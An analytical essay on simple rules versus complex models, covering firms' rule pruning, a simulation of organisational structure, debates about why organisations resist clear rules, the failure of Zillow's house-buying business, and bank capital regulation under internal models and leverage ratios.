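The firms also removed rules, a pattern that Bingham and Eisenhardt call simplification cycling. A Finnish firm that sold software to shops succeeded in Sweden by buying a local company, and made this its rule for entering countries. In Norway it added that the target company's managers must back the deal first. After problems in France it added that headquarters must keep working to integrate them after the purchase.

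Later the executives decided that acquisitions had become too expensive and slow. They deleted all their acquisition rules rather than adding more, and did not replace them. The firm entered Britain by renting a small furnished office, and the United States through partners. Similarly, an American firm dropped its rule of entering only English-speaking markets and went into France, Germany and Korea.

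Sometimes a firm made a rule more general. UNC Kenan-Flagler, Bingham's business school, describes an example in *The power of simpler strategy*, its article about the research. A Finnish firm's rule "Hire strong locals based on online resources" failed in the United States, so the firm shortened it to "Hire strong locals". It then found people in the United States through its board of directors and in Germany through headhunters.

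The shorter version nearly fails the test of whether anyone could argue the opposite, since no firm sets out to hire weak people. But the word "locals" still rules out the approach of another Finnish firm in the study, which began by sending a young, inexpensive Finn to each new country to telephone potential customers.

Bingham and Eisenhardt's main explanation for the pruning resembles the argument about bias and variance. A firm that adds a rule after every experience fits its rules to chance circumstances in a few countries, and some of the rules will contradict one another. If it deletes too many, it repeats old mistakes. A short list is also easier for staff in different countries to remember.

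The evidence for this is thin in places. The researchers chose the six firms from a larger study of twelve because these firms had learned explicitly from experience. The paper doesn't compare the performance of firms that pruned their rules with firms that didn't. An earlier study by Bingham, Eisenhardt and Furr found that firms with more rules of this kind had better-performing processes. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep the list short, unless performance falls again beyond some number of rules.

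It is also unclear whether each revision was right. The Finnish software firm's acquisition rules were based on four countries, and it might have dropped them because of a temporary rise in prices. The six firms changed their rules more often than one would expect from the earlier advice about the Ten Commandments, and the results are unknown.

### A simulated firm

Real companies provide too few cases to find the best number of rules, so Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) simulated a company in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*. In their computer model, an opportunity is a string of ten features, each a 1 or a 0. A rule also has ten positions, each a 1, a 0 or a question mark. The firm follows the rule where there is a digit, and improvises where there is a question mark by choosing a 1 or a 0 at random.

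| | Ten positions |
|---|---|
| Rule | 0 ? 1 ? 1 0 ? ? ? 0 |
| What the firm does | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

In this example, seven of the ten actions match. If the market requires six matches, the firm captures the opportunity and earns its payoff, which averages 30 points. A firm that fails can try again with new coin tosses until the opportunity disappears. The amount of structure is the number of positions the rule fixes, which is five here.

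The firm has 2,800 units of attention in each of the 200 steps in a run. An improvised action takes 10 units, a prescribed one takes 1, and checking a rule against an opportunity also takes 1. If a rule fixes three of the ten positions, an attempt takes 1 + 3 + 70 = 74 units, so the firm can make 37 attempts in a step. If it fixes eight, an attempt takes 29 units and the firm can make 96. But attempts vary less when more positions are fixed. If a rule that fixes all ten fails once against an opportunity, it will fail against it every time.

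Performance, averaged over 50 runs, was highest with three of the ten positions fixed. It fell steeply with less structure and gradually with more. Davis and colleagues conclude that too much structure is safer than too little, and that young companies should add structure quickly.

They measured the steepness by drawing a line from the peak, at 3, to each end of the scale. The bottom of the scale, at 1, is two steps from the peak, and the top, at 10, is seven. Even if the firm did equally badly at both ends, the line on the low side would be three and a half times as steep. So the result shows that each step below the best amount lowers performance more, on average, than each step above it, which matters to a manager who might be one step out. It doesn't show that extreme improvisation is worse than extreme rigidity.

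The model also separates four kinds of turbulence that people often lump together.

| Kind | Meaning in the model | Low and high settings | Effect on performance | Effect on the best amount of structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | New opportunities per step, on average | 0.6 and 1.4 | Higher | None |
| Complexity | Features the firm must get right | 4 and 8 | Lower | None |
| Ambiguity | Share of features the firm misperceives | 0 and 0.2 | Lower | None, but a wider range does about equally well |
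| Unpredictability | How evenly 1s and 0s are mixed | 0.72 and 1 | Lower | Lower, with a much narrower range |

In the simulation, only unpredictability lowered the best amount of structure. A faster flow of opportunities made every firm richer but did not change how much structure was best. This corrects the 2001 article, which had recommended simple rules for fast-moving markets.

The unpredictability score comes from information theory. It is 1 when each feature is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and 0.72 when one of the two digits turns up 80 per cent of the time. The model gives the firm's rules the same mixture of digits as the market. With an 80:20 mixture, a prescribed action is therefore right with probability

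0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

while a coin toss is right half the time. More structure then means fewer mistakes, which makes up for the loss of variety, and a broad range of rules does about equally well. With an even mixture, a prescribed action is right only half the time too. Structure saves attention but no longer prevents mistakes, and the plateau becomes a narrow peak.

Davis and colleagues then wrote a formula to clarify the reasoning. They let efficiency grow with the amount of structure x as ln(x), the natural logarithm, so that each addition helps less than the one before. Flexibility shrinks as 1/x. Multiplying the two gives ln(x)/x. Unpredictability, u, has two effects. It brings more varied opportunities, which a firm with little structure can sometimes catch, and this adds ln(u)/x. It also makes everything harder, so they divide the whole by u:

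performance = ln(ux) ÷ (ux)

The curve rises while ln(ux) is below 1 and falls after that, so it peaks where ux equals e, about 2.718. The best amount of structure is therefore x = e/u, which is 2.72 when u is 1 and 1.81 when u is 1.5.

| Amount of structure, x | Performance when u = 1 | Performance when u = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
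| 10 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The range of good choices also narrows as u rises. Performance stays within 10% of its peak for x between about 1.8 and 4.6 when u is 1, and between about 1.2 and 3.1 when u is 1.5.

At the formula's peak, ux always equals e, so the best possible performance is 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of u. Davis and colleagues divided by u to represent a general decline in performance, and they argue that even well-run firms capture few opportunities in unpredictable markets. Their formula cannot show this, because a firm that adjusts its structure correctly loses nothing as u rises.

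The formula doesn't independently support the simulation either. Davis and colleagues say they did not derive it from the model, and they chose its form after others, including straight lines, had failed to reproduce the results. Its u is also on a different scale from the simulation's unpredictability score, which can't exceed 1.

The simulation's assumptions limit its lessons for real companies. The firm never learns what its rules should contain and keeps the same ones for all 200 steps, so the model doesn't cover how firms revise their rules. The rules fit the market's general pattern because the researchers built them that way, and even then the fit is clumsy. In a market where 80 per cent of the features are 1s, a firm that noticed this would prescribe only 1s and be right 80 per cent of the time, rather than 68 per cent.

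Nobody in the model reacts to the rules. Competitors affect only the flow of opportunities, and the opportunities don't change to fit a firm's rules. But a real start-up with 80 employees that hoped to sell itself to Cisco could dismiss five of them and give its salespeople engineering titles to meet Cisco's acquisition rules.

Employees also respond to a company's rules. Lego's children's clothing met every condition on the company's checklist for new products except that it should stimulate creativity, so the team added mix-and-match pieces that let children put together their own outfits. Eisenhardt and Sull present this as the checklist improving a product. It may have, but a team that badly wanted approval might have found an equally good argument that the original clothes stimulated creativity.

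### Why organisations resist simple rules

Clear rules are often unpopular even where they seem to work well. The economist Robin Hanson collected a dozen examples in *Who Likes Simple Rules?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. People would rather have speed limits enforced by police officers, who can use their judgement, than by cameras. Governments often lease land through informal negotiation, although one study found that auctioned leases brought in 67 per cent more up front and were 44 per cent more productive. Hanson's university department tells new professors to publish enough papers in good journals to earn tenure, a permanent post, but refuses to say how many papers or which journals.

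Hanson acknowledges that discretion can help with unusual cases, but he thinks most people like it because they consider themselves likeable and well connected, and so expect officials or managers to make exceptions for them. They also want to look like people who benefit from informal decisions, since asking for a neutral procedure can seem like admitting they have no influence.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Hanson in *Simple Rules of Law* (2019). He agrees that people resist simple rules, and thinks that in some of Hanson's examples insiders use complexity to steal money unnoticed. But he gives more weight to other causes, beginning with Goodhart's law. If a department announced which journals counted towards tenure, candidates would publish in the easiest ones on the list. The department would also attract people willing to neglect everything else to raise their count, and its rule would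 prevent it from turning them down.

Another cause is blame, because a written criterion gives critics, and possibly a court, something to attack. Companies must weigh safety against cost, for example, but juries have punished firms severely for putting an explicit value on a human life. Managers therefore have reason to keep their criteria vague even when they apply them consistently. Sometimes a formula also protects people from blame, because nobody has to refuse a request personally. Mowshowitz thinks Britain's National Health Service is right to ration treatments by a formula, partly for this reason.

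He also stresses that someone who can approve or refuse a proposal has power over everybody who may one day need approval, including on unrelated matters. A simple rule takes away that power. Colleagues would have less reason to please a Cisco executive who had to reject every acquisition target with more than 75 employees than one who could make exceptions.

These explanations imply different objectors. If Hanson is right, people who expect favours should resist, including quite junior ones. If power matters more, resistance should come mainly from decision-makers. The biotechnology company fits the second account better. One of its development managers told Eisenhardt and Sull, "It would be so liberating if only I had a few guidelines". The senior managers, who rejected most of the proposals, may have had rules in mind, but nobody else knew what they were. This is one anecdote, and neither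 Hanson nor Mowshowitz tested his explanation inside organisations.

If Goodhart's law is the main reason people object to simple rules, they should object most where others can react to the rule. Few people mind a shopkeeper's rule for reordering screws. Hanson has proposed a rule for the much harder case of dismissing a chief executive. Traders would bet on the company's share price if the chief executive stayed and if he left, and the company would dismiss him if the second price was higher.

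Suppose the prices are 100 if the chief executive stays and 105 if he leaves. Under the rule, he should go. He could save his job by raising the first price, which would mean running the company better, or by lowering the second. Mowshowitz expected chief executives to make their own departure as damaging as possible, and a commenter suggested that they would sabotage the search for a successor. If such tactics brought the second price down to 95, he would keep his job under the rule, although the company would be no better run.

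Another commenter explained that the rule would apply only at the end of each quarter and the board could still dismiss the chief executive at other times for other reasons. Mowshowitz thought this version was better but still expected it to distort behaviour. Someone also asked how much less of this sabotage to expect under the present system, where a chief executive who is hard to replace is also hard to dismiss.

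## Zillow's house-buying algorithm

Zillow, a US property website, used a complex model to decide how much to pay for thousands of houses. Its Zillow Offers business, started in 2018, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. In November 2021, Zillow decided to close it after house prices began rising more slowly than the company expected.

### From price estimate to cash offer

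Zillow began publishing the Zestimate, a computer's estimate of a home's value, in 2006. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, half of these estimates were within 2.65 per cent of the sale price for homes listed for sale. For homes not on the market the figure was 7.26 per cent, probably in part because an asking price is good evidence of what a home will sell for. Many owners who wanted an offer from Zillow had not listed their homes, so the larger error is more relevant to its house-buying. For a home at $387,600, the average price of those Zillow sold in 2021, an error of that size is about $28,000.

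Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reports that Zillow used its website to invite the owners of more than 500,000 homes in 20 markets to sell to it for their Zestimate, the company's estimate of a home's price. If an owner accepted, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information about the home, paid cash, made light repairs and put the home back on the market. Current and former employees said that more than 100 analysts also checked the algorithm's prices against comparable sales.

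Zillow wanted to be a market maker, a dealer who earns a small margin on each trade without betting on prices. But it owned each home for months, so it had to forecast the home's price three to six months ahead, which is harder than estimating its current price. While the business was growing, managers aimed to keep the average return, before interest, within 2 per cent of break-even. They hoped for 4 to 5 per cent once the business was large, or roughly $15,500 to $19,400 on the average home.

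### The summer of 2021

In August 2021 Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, told investors that the company was back on track to buy 5,000 homes a month and reach $20 billion in annual revenue. *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) records that Zillow had bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter, more than double the number in the first. Its average return was 5.76 per cent, or about $21,000 a home, because prices had risen quickly between purchase and resale. Managers expected the return to fall back as price growth slowed. They had also been testing how owners responded to better offers, and Barton said many more were accepting.

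In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that the value of the homes it held grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021.

House prices kept rising that summer, but more slowly. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and the buyer expects prices to rise by 1.5 per cent a month, to $437,000 after six months. If prices rise by only 0.5 per cent a month, the home will sell for $412,000, and a company that based its offer on the forecast will be $25,000 worse off than it planned.

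Zillow (2021) gave a similar account on its November earnings call, where the finance chief, Allen Parker, said that the forecasts had not kept up with accelerating prices early in the year and that price growth then slowed sharply. Zillow had launched a new version of the Zestimate in 2021 that reacted faster to market trends. A model that reacts faster would have helped in the spring, but it can also project that a trend will continue just as it is ending.

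Growth in home sales also slowed. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most. Sales of these homes were 48 per cent higher in May than a year earlier, but by the autumn the annual increase was about 3 per cent. The May figure exaggerates the change, because May 2020 fell during the first pandemic lockdowns. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, the housing economist Ali Wolf says that "COVID broke our models".

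On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, saying that it lacked the capacity to renovate the ones it had. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The next day, 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million.

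Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home it sold in the last quarter of the year. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

It is harder to establish how much the growth targets raised the offers. Parker said that managers had decided to buy faster after a good first quarter, and the August call shows that they deliberately made offers more attractive. The annual report, however, describes buying homes above their eventual resale value as unintentional. Both can be true, because managers may have meant to pay more than before while expecting the homes to resell for even more. Public evidence that staff overrode the model's prices to meet a target is much weaker than the evidence that managers wanted to buy more homes.

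### Which owners accept

Homeowners chose whether to accept Zillow's offers, and an owner may know about problems that an inspector might miss, such as a noisy neighbour or a cellar that floods each spring. Mind Matters (2021), a website about artificial intelligence, blames Zillow's losses on its algorithms' inability to account for everything that homeowners and estate agents know.

Suppose that each offer equals the home's true value plus an error. The errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know the true value and accept only offers above it. They therefore refuse the half of the offers that are too low, and Zillow buys the other half, which are too high by an average of

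$20,000 × √(2/π) = $15,958

The company's offers are right on average, but it overpays by about $16,000 on the homes it buys, a problem economists call adverse selection. That would use up all or most of the margin Zillow hoped to earn at scale. Shrinking the estimates towards the average corrects for luck in a bank's branch survey, but it does not remove adverse selection, because the owner still knows more about the home than the company does.

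Owners also misjudge what their homes are worth. If their errors are independent of the company's and just as large, the average overpayment falls to about $11,300. Halving the error of the company's model would also halve the $16,000.

The company could also offer less than its estimate. With a fixed discount,

average overpayment = $20,000 × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)) − discount

where z is the discount divided by $20,000, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area beyond it, which is also the share of owners who accept. Some owners will take less than the full value in return for a quick and certain sale. If they would give up $20,000, z becomes the discount minus $20,000, divided by $20,000. The table gives both cases.

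| Discount | Share accepting, if owners want full value | Average price paid | Share accepting, if owners would give up $20,000 | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $16,000 above value | 84% | $5,800 above value |
| $10,000 | 31% | $12,800 above | 69% | $200 above |
| $20,000 | 16% | $10,500 above | 50% | $4,000 below |
| $30,000 | 7% | $8,800 above | 31% | $7,200 below |
| $40,000 | 2% | $7,500 above | 16% | $9,500 below |

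If owners insist on full value, a discount of $20,000 removes two-thirds of the deals and the company still overpays by $10,500 on the rest. No discount can make these purchases profitable, because such owners never sell for less than the home is worth.

The business therefore depends on people who will pay for convenience. A figure of $20,000 is reasonable, since Zillow put estate agents' commissions at 5 to 6 per cent of the price of an average home, which was then $366,400. But Zillow also had to resell each home, and its selling costs were 3.8 per cent of revenue, or nearly $15,000 on its average sale, which is more than the gain in any row of the table. On these numbers, Zillow would lose money unless its repairs added more value than they cost or prices rose while it owned the home. In early 2021, rising prices provided that extra profit.

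Because of selection, the share of owners who accept an offer is a misleading sign of success. Cutting the discount from $30,000 to $10,000 more than doubles that share and wipes out the gain. In August Zillow credited its higher acceptance rate to better pricing models and automation, but acceptance also rises when offers are too generous. Even so, only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer took it. Barton gave this as a reason for closing, because the company was disappointing the other 90 per cent. The 10 per cent who accepted probably included a high proportion of the owners whose homes Zillow had overvalued.

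Selection can also make a forecasting mistake more expensive. Suppose a company asks for a $20,000 discount from owners who would give up $20,000, and half of them accept. If the company's forecast is $20,000 too high, the discount disappears and 84 per cent accept, so it buys two-thirds more homes and gets a worse deal on each. This assumes that owners can predict their homes' sale prices better than the company can, which many may not have been able to do in a market that surprised professional forecasters. Selection was also present in the profitable second quarter, so it cannot explain why Zillow's returns changed so much.

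### Was the model sound?

Some critics blame the managers more than the model, arguing that they put growth ahead of profit and stopped balancing price predictions against the need to buy carefully. Zillow admits it overestimated how quickly it could expand. Homes had to wait for renovation crews, so Zillow held them longer than it had planned. Barton said on the November call that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets.

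In the last quarter, homes also resold for more than Zillow expected. Write-downs were $93 million, compared with a forecast of $240 million to $265 million. This suggests that the market was stronger than managers had feared in November. They had misjudged prices again, this time by being too pessimistic about homes the company already owned or had agreed to buy.

Buying homes faster increased the number on which Zillow lost money, and the higher offers that came with this probably increased the loss on each. But the average return fell from a gain of 5.76 per cent to a loss of 6.19 per cent in two quarters, and most of that change is hard to explain without a forecasting error. Growing slowly would also have been difficult, because Zillow had always said that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale.

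Barton closed the business because such errors would cost too much at that scale. With $20 billion of sales a year, one quarter like the last of 2021 would lose about $310 million. Zillow's main business, which sells advertising and services to estate agents and landlords, earned $545 million before tax in all of 2021. Barton said that the company could have blamed rare events and adjusted its model, but that it would be naive to assume they would not happen again. In April 2022, Zillow repeated to shareholders that the house-buying business was too risky and volatile, and offered too little return (Zillow, 2022).

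### Opendoor

Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, bought homes in the same way through the same summer and stayed in the business. Its survival is evidence that such a company can work, but it lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply. Another competitor, Redfin, closed its home-buying unit that year.

StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that revenue fell 43.7 per cent from a year earlier, from about $1.57 billion to $883 million. Operating profit before interest, tax and several other costs fell from roughly $23 million to a loss of $4 million. Opendoor's market value was $3.8 billion in early August 2026. By 19 November it was around $1.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies Surges 13% in After-Hours Trading to $1.46* (2026).

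Zillow could close its home-buying business and go back to a profitable one, while buying and selling homes was most of what Opendoor did. The fact that Opendoor kept buying homes may therefore be weak evidence that its forecasts were better.

### What a simple limit could have done

Zillow already had a simple limit, an average return within 2 per cent of break-even, but nobody had to act when the return went outside it. Britain's money targets of the 1970s had the same weakness. A stricter rule would have stopped purchases from growing whenever the return was outside the range. In August 2021 the return was nearly three times the upper limit, so this rule would have kept third-quarter purchases at about 3,800 homes instead of 9,680. For a dealer who does not mean to bet on prices, an unexpectedly large profit suggests that the forecasts are wrong, but few managers would welcome a rule that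 stops them expanding because profits are too high.

A rule to stop buying when resale margins fall would have acted later than one that compared each week's resale prices with the forecasts for those homes. Zillow earned excellent margins in the second quarter on homes it had bought months before. By the time margins fell, it would already have signed contracts to buy thousands more.

Zillow could also have capped the number of homes it held at, say, twice the number it had sold in the previous quarter. It sold 2,086 homes in the second quarter, so the cap for the end of September would have been 4,172, but it held about 10,000. Under the cap it could have bought roughly 3,850 homes in the third quarter, and if losses were proportional to the number of homes held, the write-down would have been about $130 million instead of $304 million. A multiple of two is easy to choose in hindsight,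 but a multiple of four would also have restricted Zillow.

The cap would need to include homes that the company had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Otherwise, staff with a buying target could keep within the cap by signing contracts with late completion dates. At the end of June Zillow had $1.2 billion of homes under contract, and after it stopped signing contracts in October, purchases continued to close until the end of January 2022.

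With a cap, the model could still have chosen which homes to buy and how much to offer. The cap would have reduced Zillow's profits if prices had kept accelerating, but a cap limits the damage from a wrong model even when nobody knows the model is wrong. Bank regulators combine banks' own risk models with simple floors for a similar reason.

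## Bank capital: internal risk models against a single ratio

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it never has to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. A bank with assets of 1,000 that owes 960 to depositors and other lenders has capital of 40, so it can lose 40 before it owes more than it owns. Borrowing more raises the shareholders' return in good years, but if the bank fails, depositors, taxpayers and other banks bear much of the cost. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

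Regulators want banks to survive the next crisis, but nobody can measure in advance whether a bank will. They use the ratio of capital to assets as a proxy, and have disagreed for decades about how much to adjust the assets for risk.

### One bank under four rules

Most capital requirements use risk weights, percentages that determine how much of each asset counts. Suppose a bank holds 500 in government bonds with a weight of 0 per cent and 500 in company loans with a weight of 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are 500, so its average risk weight is 50 per cent. If it must hold capital worth 8 per cent of these risk-weighted assets, it needs 40.

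Regulators let many large banks replace the standard risk weights with weights from their own statistical models, known as internal models. If this bank's model gives its loans a weight of 40 per cent, its average risk weight falls to 20 per cent and it needs only 16 of capital. With that much capital and the same bonds and loans, it would fail after losing 3.2 per cent of the loans instead of 8 per cent.

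The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, without risk weights. With a minimum of 3 per cent, the bank needs 30 of capital whatever its model estimates. But the leverage ratio also ignores real changes in risk. If the bank sells 300 of its bonds and lends the money to companies, the requirement under standard weights rises from 40 to 64, but the leverage requirement stays at 30.

An output floor limits how far a bank's internal model can lower its capital requirement. Under a floor of 72.5 per cent, a bank needs at least 72.5 per cent of the capital that the standard risk weights would require. The table shows the capital that each rule would require of three banks with assets of 1,000. Actual rules add buffers and define capital and assets in more detail.

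| Rule | 900 bonds, 100 loans | 500 bonds, 500 loans | 200 bonds, 800 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, standard weights | 8 | 40 | 64 |
| 8%, the bank's own model | 3.2 | 16 | 25.6 |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 5.8 | 29 | 46.4 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The leverage ratio is by far the strictest rule for the most cautious bank, but for the bank with the most loans it requires less than half as much capital as the standard risk weights.

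### From five risk weights to millions of estimates

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, agreed the first international minimum, Basel I, in 1988. It had five risk weights between 0 and 100 per cent. Loans to sound and struggling companies both counted at 100 per cent, so a bank could earn more by lending to the struggling ones without needing more capital. Banks exploited such gaps in the 1990s, and the Committee turned to models that could distinguish between borrowers. It allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks in 1996 and for loans in Basel II, agreed in 2004. Banks that used models were meant to need less capital, as a reward for managing risk better.

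For a company loan, the bank's model estimates the borrower's probability of default within a year. More advanced models also estimate what share of the loan the bank would lose. A formula written by the Committee then sets the capital needed to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand:

capital per 100 lent = share lost × (default rate in that year − usual default rate) × adjustment for the loan's length

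For a probability of default of 1 per cent, the formula assumes that 14 per cent of such borrowers would default in the very bad year. If the bank loses 45 per cent of each defaulted loan, the capital requirement is 0.45 × (14 − 1) = 5.9 per cent of the amount lent. The adjustment for a loan lasting two and a half years raises it to 7.4 per cent. For a probability of default of 0.5 per cent, the requirement is 5.6 per cent. Estimating the probability at 0.5 per cent when it is really 1 per cent therefore cuts the required capital by about a quarter.

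*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, argued that this approach had gone too far. Andrew Haldane was then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros was an economist there. The title refers to how dogs catch frisbees, using the same gaze rule as baseball fielders.

Basel I had 30 pages and Basel II had 347. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, brought the total to 616. Some of the growth came from new subjects, such as how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold. National versions grew faster, from 18 pages in the United States and 13 in Britain under Basel I to more than 1,000 in each country.

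Page counts are a rough guide to complexity, and Haldane and Madouros thought they understated it. They roughly guessed that a large bank relied on thousands or tens of thousands of estimated and preset numbers for its loans. Its trading models could need several million, because they use a covariance for every pair of several thousand prices and rates. With 3,000 prices and rates, a bank has to estimate 3,000 × 3,001 ÷ 2, or about 4.5 million, variances and covariances. Five years of daily data would supply about 3.75 million observations, less than one per estimate, and Haldane and Madouros say a typical trading model might have less than five years of data. Loan models might have 20 to 30 years of data, hardly more than one crisis cycle, from which to judge how bad the worst year in a thousand would be.

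Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators face uncertainty, in Knight's sense, rather than risk, so a rule fitted closely to past data is likely to have high variance. They also argued that complex rules encourage people to concentrate on the small print. They thought that having so many detailed weights made it nearly impossible for investors to compare banks and gave banks almost unlimited room to reduce their capital requirements.

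According to Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, Haldane said after the speech that he was proposing a bargain in which banks would get simpler rules and less intrusive supervision in return for structural reform. Many commentators took the speech as a plea for lighter regulation, but a regulator who adopted only the simpler rules would be leaving out the structural reform.

### Which ratio separated failed banks from survivors

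Haldane and Madouros also compared the two ratios on about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failures because they went into resolution (an official process for dealing with a failing bank) or needed government intervention during the crisis.

Before the crisis, the banks that later failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of the survivors, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The risk-based ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one regression, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure, with or without controls for economic growth and credit. The market value of a bank's shares relative to its total assets predicted failure even better, with about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-based ratio.

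These were preliminary results from research by Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, an economist at the Bank of England. The Bank published the finished study, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), two years later. It reached the same broad conclusion, that simple indicators often predicted bank failures in the crisis better than complex ones. The researchers built a short decision tree that flags a bank as vulnerable after at most four yes-or-no questions, starting with its leverage ratio. The tree was about as accurate as a regression that used more information. In a separate exercise on calculating capital requirements, they found that simple methods can beat complex ones when data are limited.

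The comparison of large banks is weaker evidence against internal models than it appears. Most countries began applying Basel II in 2007 or 2008, so banks probably calculated their pre-crisis ratios mostly with Basel I's five risk weights and used internal models only for trading risks. The result therefore mainly shows that crude risk weights failed. It also covers a single crisis, and whether a bank received government help depended partly on politics.

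Another possible explanation, suggested by Goodhart's law, is that the leverage ratio was informative because most regulators were not yet enforcing it. Few countries outside North America had a leverage limit before the crisis, so most large banks had little reason to manage that ratio, while all of them had to satisfy a risk-based minimum.

Results for smaller American banks, which had long faced a leverage limit, fit this explanation. Among about 8,500 insured banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-based ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that the limit may have pushed these banks towards riskier assets, which the risk-based ratio would pick up, and that the risks of small regional banks may be easier to weigh. But the small banks also faced a risk-based minimum, and that ratio still predicted failure,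 so Goodhart's law can't be the whole explanation.

Haldane and Madouros used the same American banks to test how many indicators a supervisor should combine. They fitted a model with five indicators, covering capital, loan quality, management, earnings and liquidity, to random samples of banks and used it to predict failures among 4,279 others. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size.

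With samples of 100 banks, the model predicted worse than each of its five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. A sample of that size contains about five failures on average, which is hardly enough to estimate five weights. With 1,000 banks, or about 52 failures, the model predicted better than the equal-chance assumption but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone. All the banks came from the same crisis, so the test can't show whether liquidity would be the best indicator in the next one.

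### What German banks estimated about their own loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested internal models more directly by comparing the default rates that German banks predicted with the actual rates. For loans under the model-based rules, the predictions were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low.

A gap like this could have an innocent cause. The models came into use just before a severe recession, when any forecast based on earlier years would probably have been too low. To account for this, the researchers used the models' gradual introduction in Germany. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years the same bank had some loans under its models and others under standard weights, and the recession affected both.

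The banks also estimated default probabilities for loans still under the standard weights, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital they needed. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper that used the German credit register, found no underprediction for those loans. A bank's forecasts were too low only where a low forecast reduced the capital required. The banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move first, so some other difference between the two groups of loans could contribute to this result. But they had good reason to start with the loans on which they had the most data, which should have made the forecasts for those loans more accurate.

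*The limits of model-based regulation*, a later summary of the same research, reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but significantly lower risk weights. Banks also charged more interest on these loans, so they seem to have known that the loans were riskier, even though the figures they used for regulation showed the opposite. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022 reports larger underestimates of risk at banks with more to gain from them.

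Under the Committee's formula, an error of this size can cut the capital a bank holds against a loan by a third. If a company's true probability of default is 1.5 per cent and the bank reports 0.5, the bank holds 5.6 of capital per 100 lent instead of 8.4. Behn and colleagues found that the banks' total credit risk rose, although the reform was meant to reduce it, and concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would serve financial stability better.

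Their evidence of gaming is strong, but it does not show which simple rule to use. Basel I was also simple and transparent, and banks exploited it by choosing riskier borrowers within each risk category. With internal models, banks could keep the same borrowers and change the risk estimates, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

### When the leverage ratio sets the limit

A bank usually has to meet several requirements at once. The one that demands the most capital, which regulators call the binding requirement, is the one that influences the bank's choices.

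Suppose a bank earns 0.8 on every 100 it lends to companies and 0.15 on every 100 of government bonds, after all costs and expected losses. Under standard risk weights, 100 of loans needs 8 of capital, so the loans return 10 per cent on that capital. The bonds need no capital, so the bank can hold them without reducing its lending. If a 3 per cent leverage ratio is binding instead, 100 of either asset needs 3 of capital. The loans then return 27 per cent and the bonds 5 per cent, so shareholders will want the bank to sell bonds and lend more.

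The staff memo for the Federal Reserve's *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025) reports that leverage limits had often become binding for the largest American banks, and warns that this discourages them from low-risk, low-return business such as trading US government bonds. It does not measure how much extra risk the banks took as a result.

In a 2017 working paper for the European Central Bank, the economists Jonathan Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang showed in a theoretical model that banks bound by a leverage ratio take more risk, and found support for this in data on a large sample of European banks. They also found that the additional capital more than made up for the additional risk, so highly indebted banks became less likely to get into serious trouble. Their results therefore support having the limit despite this side effect.

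Requiring both measures limits how much risk a bank can add. The bank in the table with 900 of bonds and 100 of loans needs 30 of capital under the leverage ratio, and the standard weights require less than that until it has 375 of loans. It can therefore swap 275 of its bonds for loans without needing more capital. Beyond that, each new loan requires capital equal to 8 per cent of its value.

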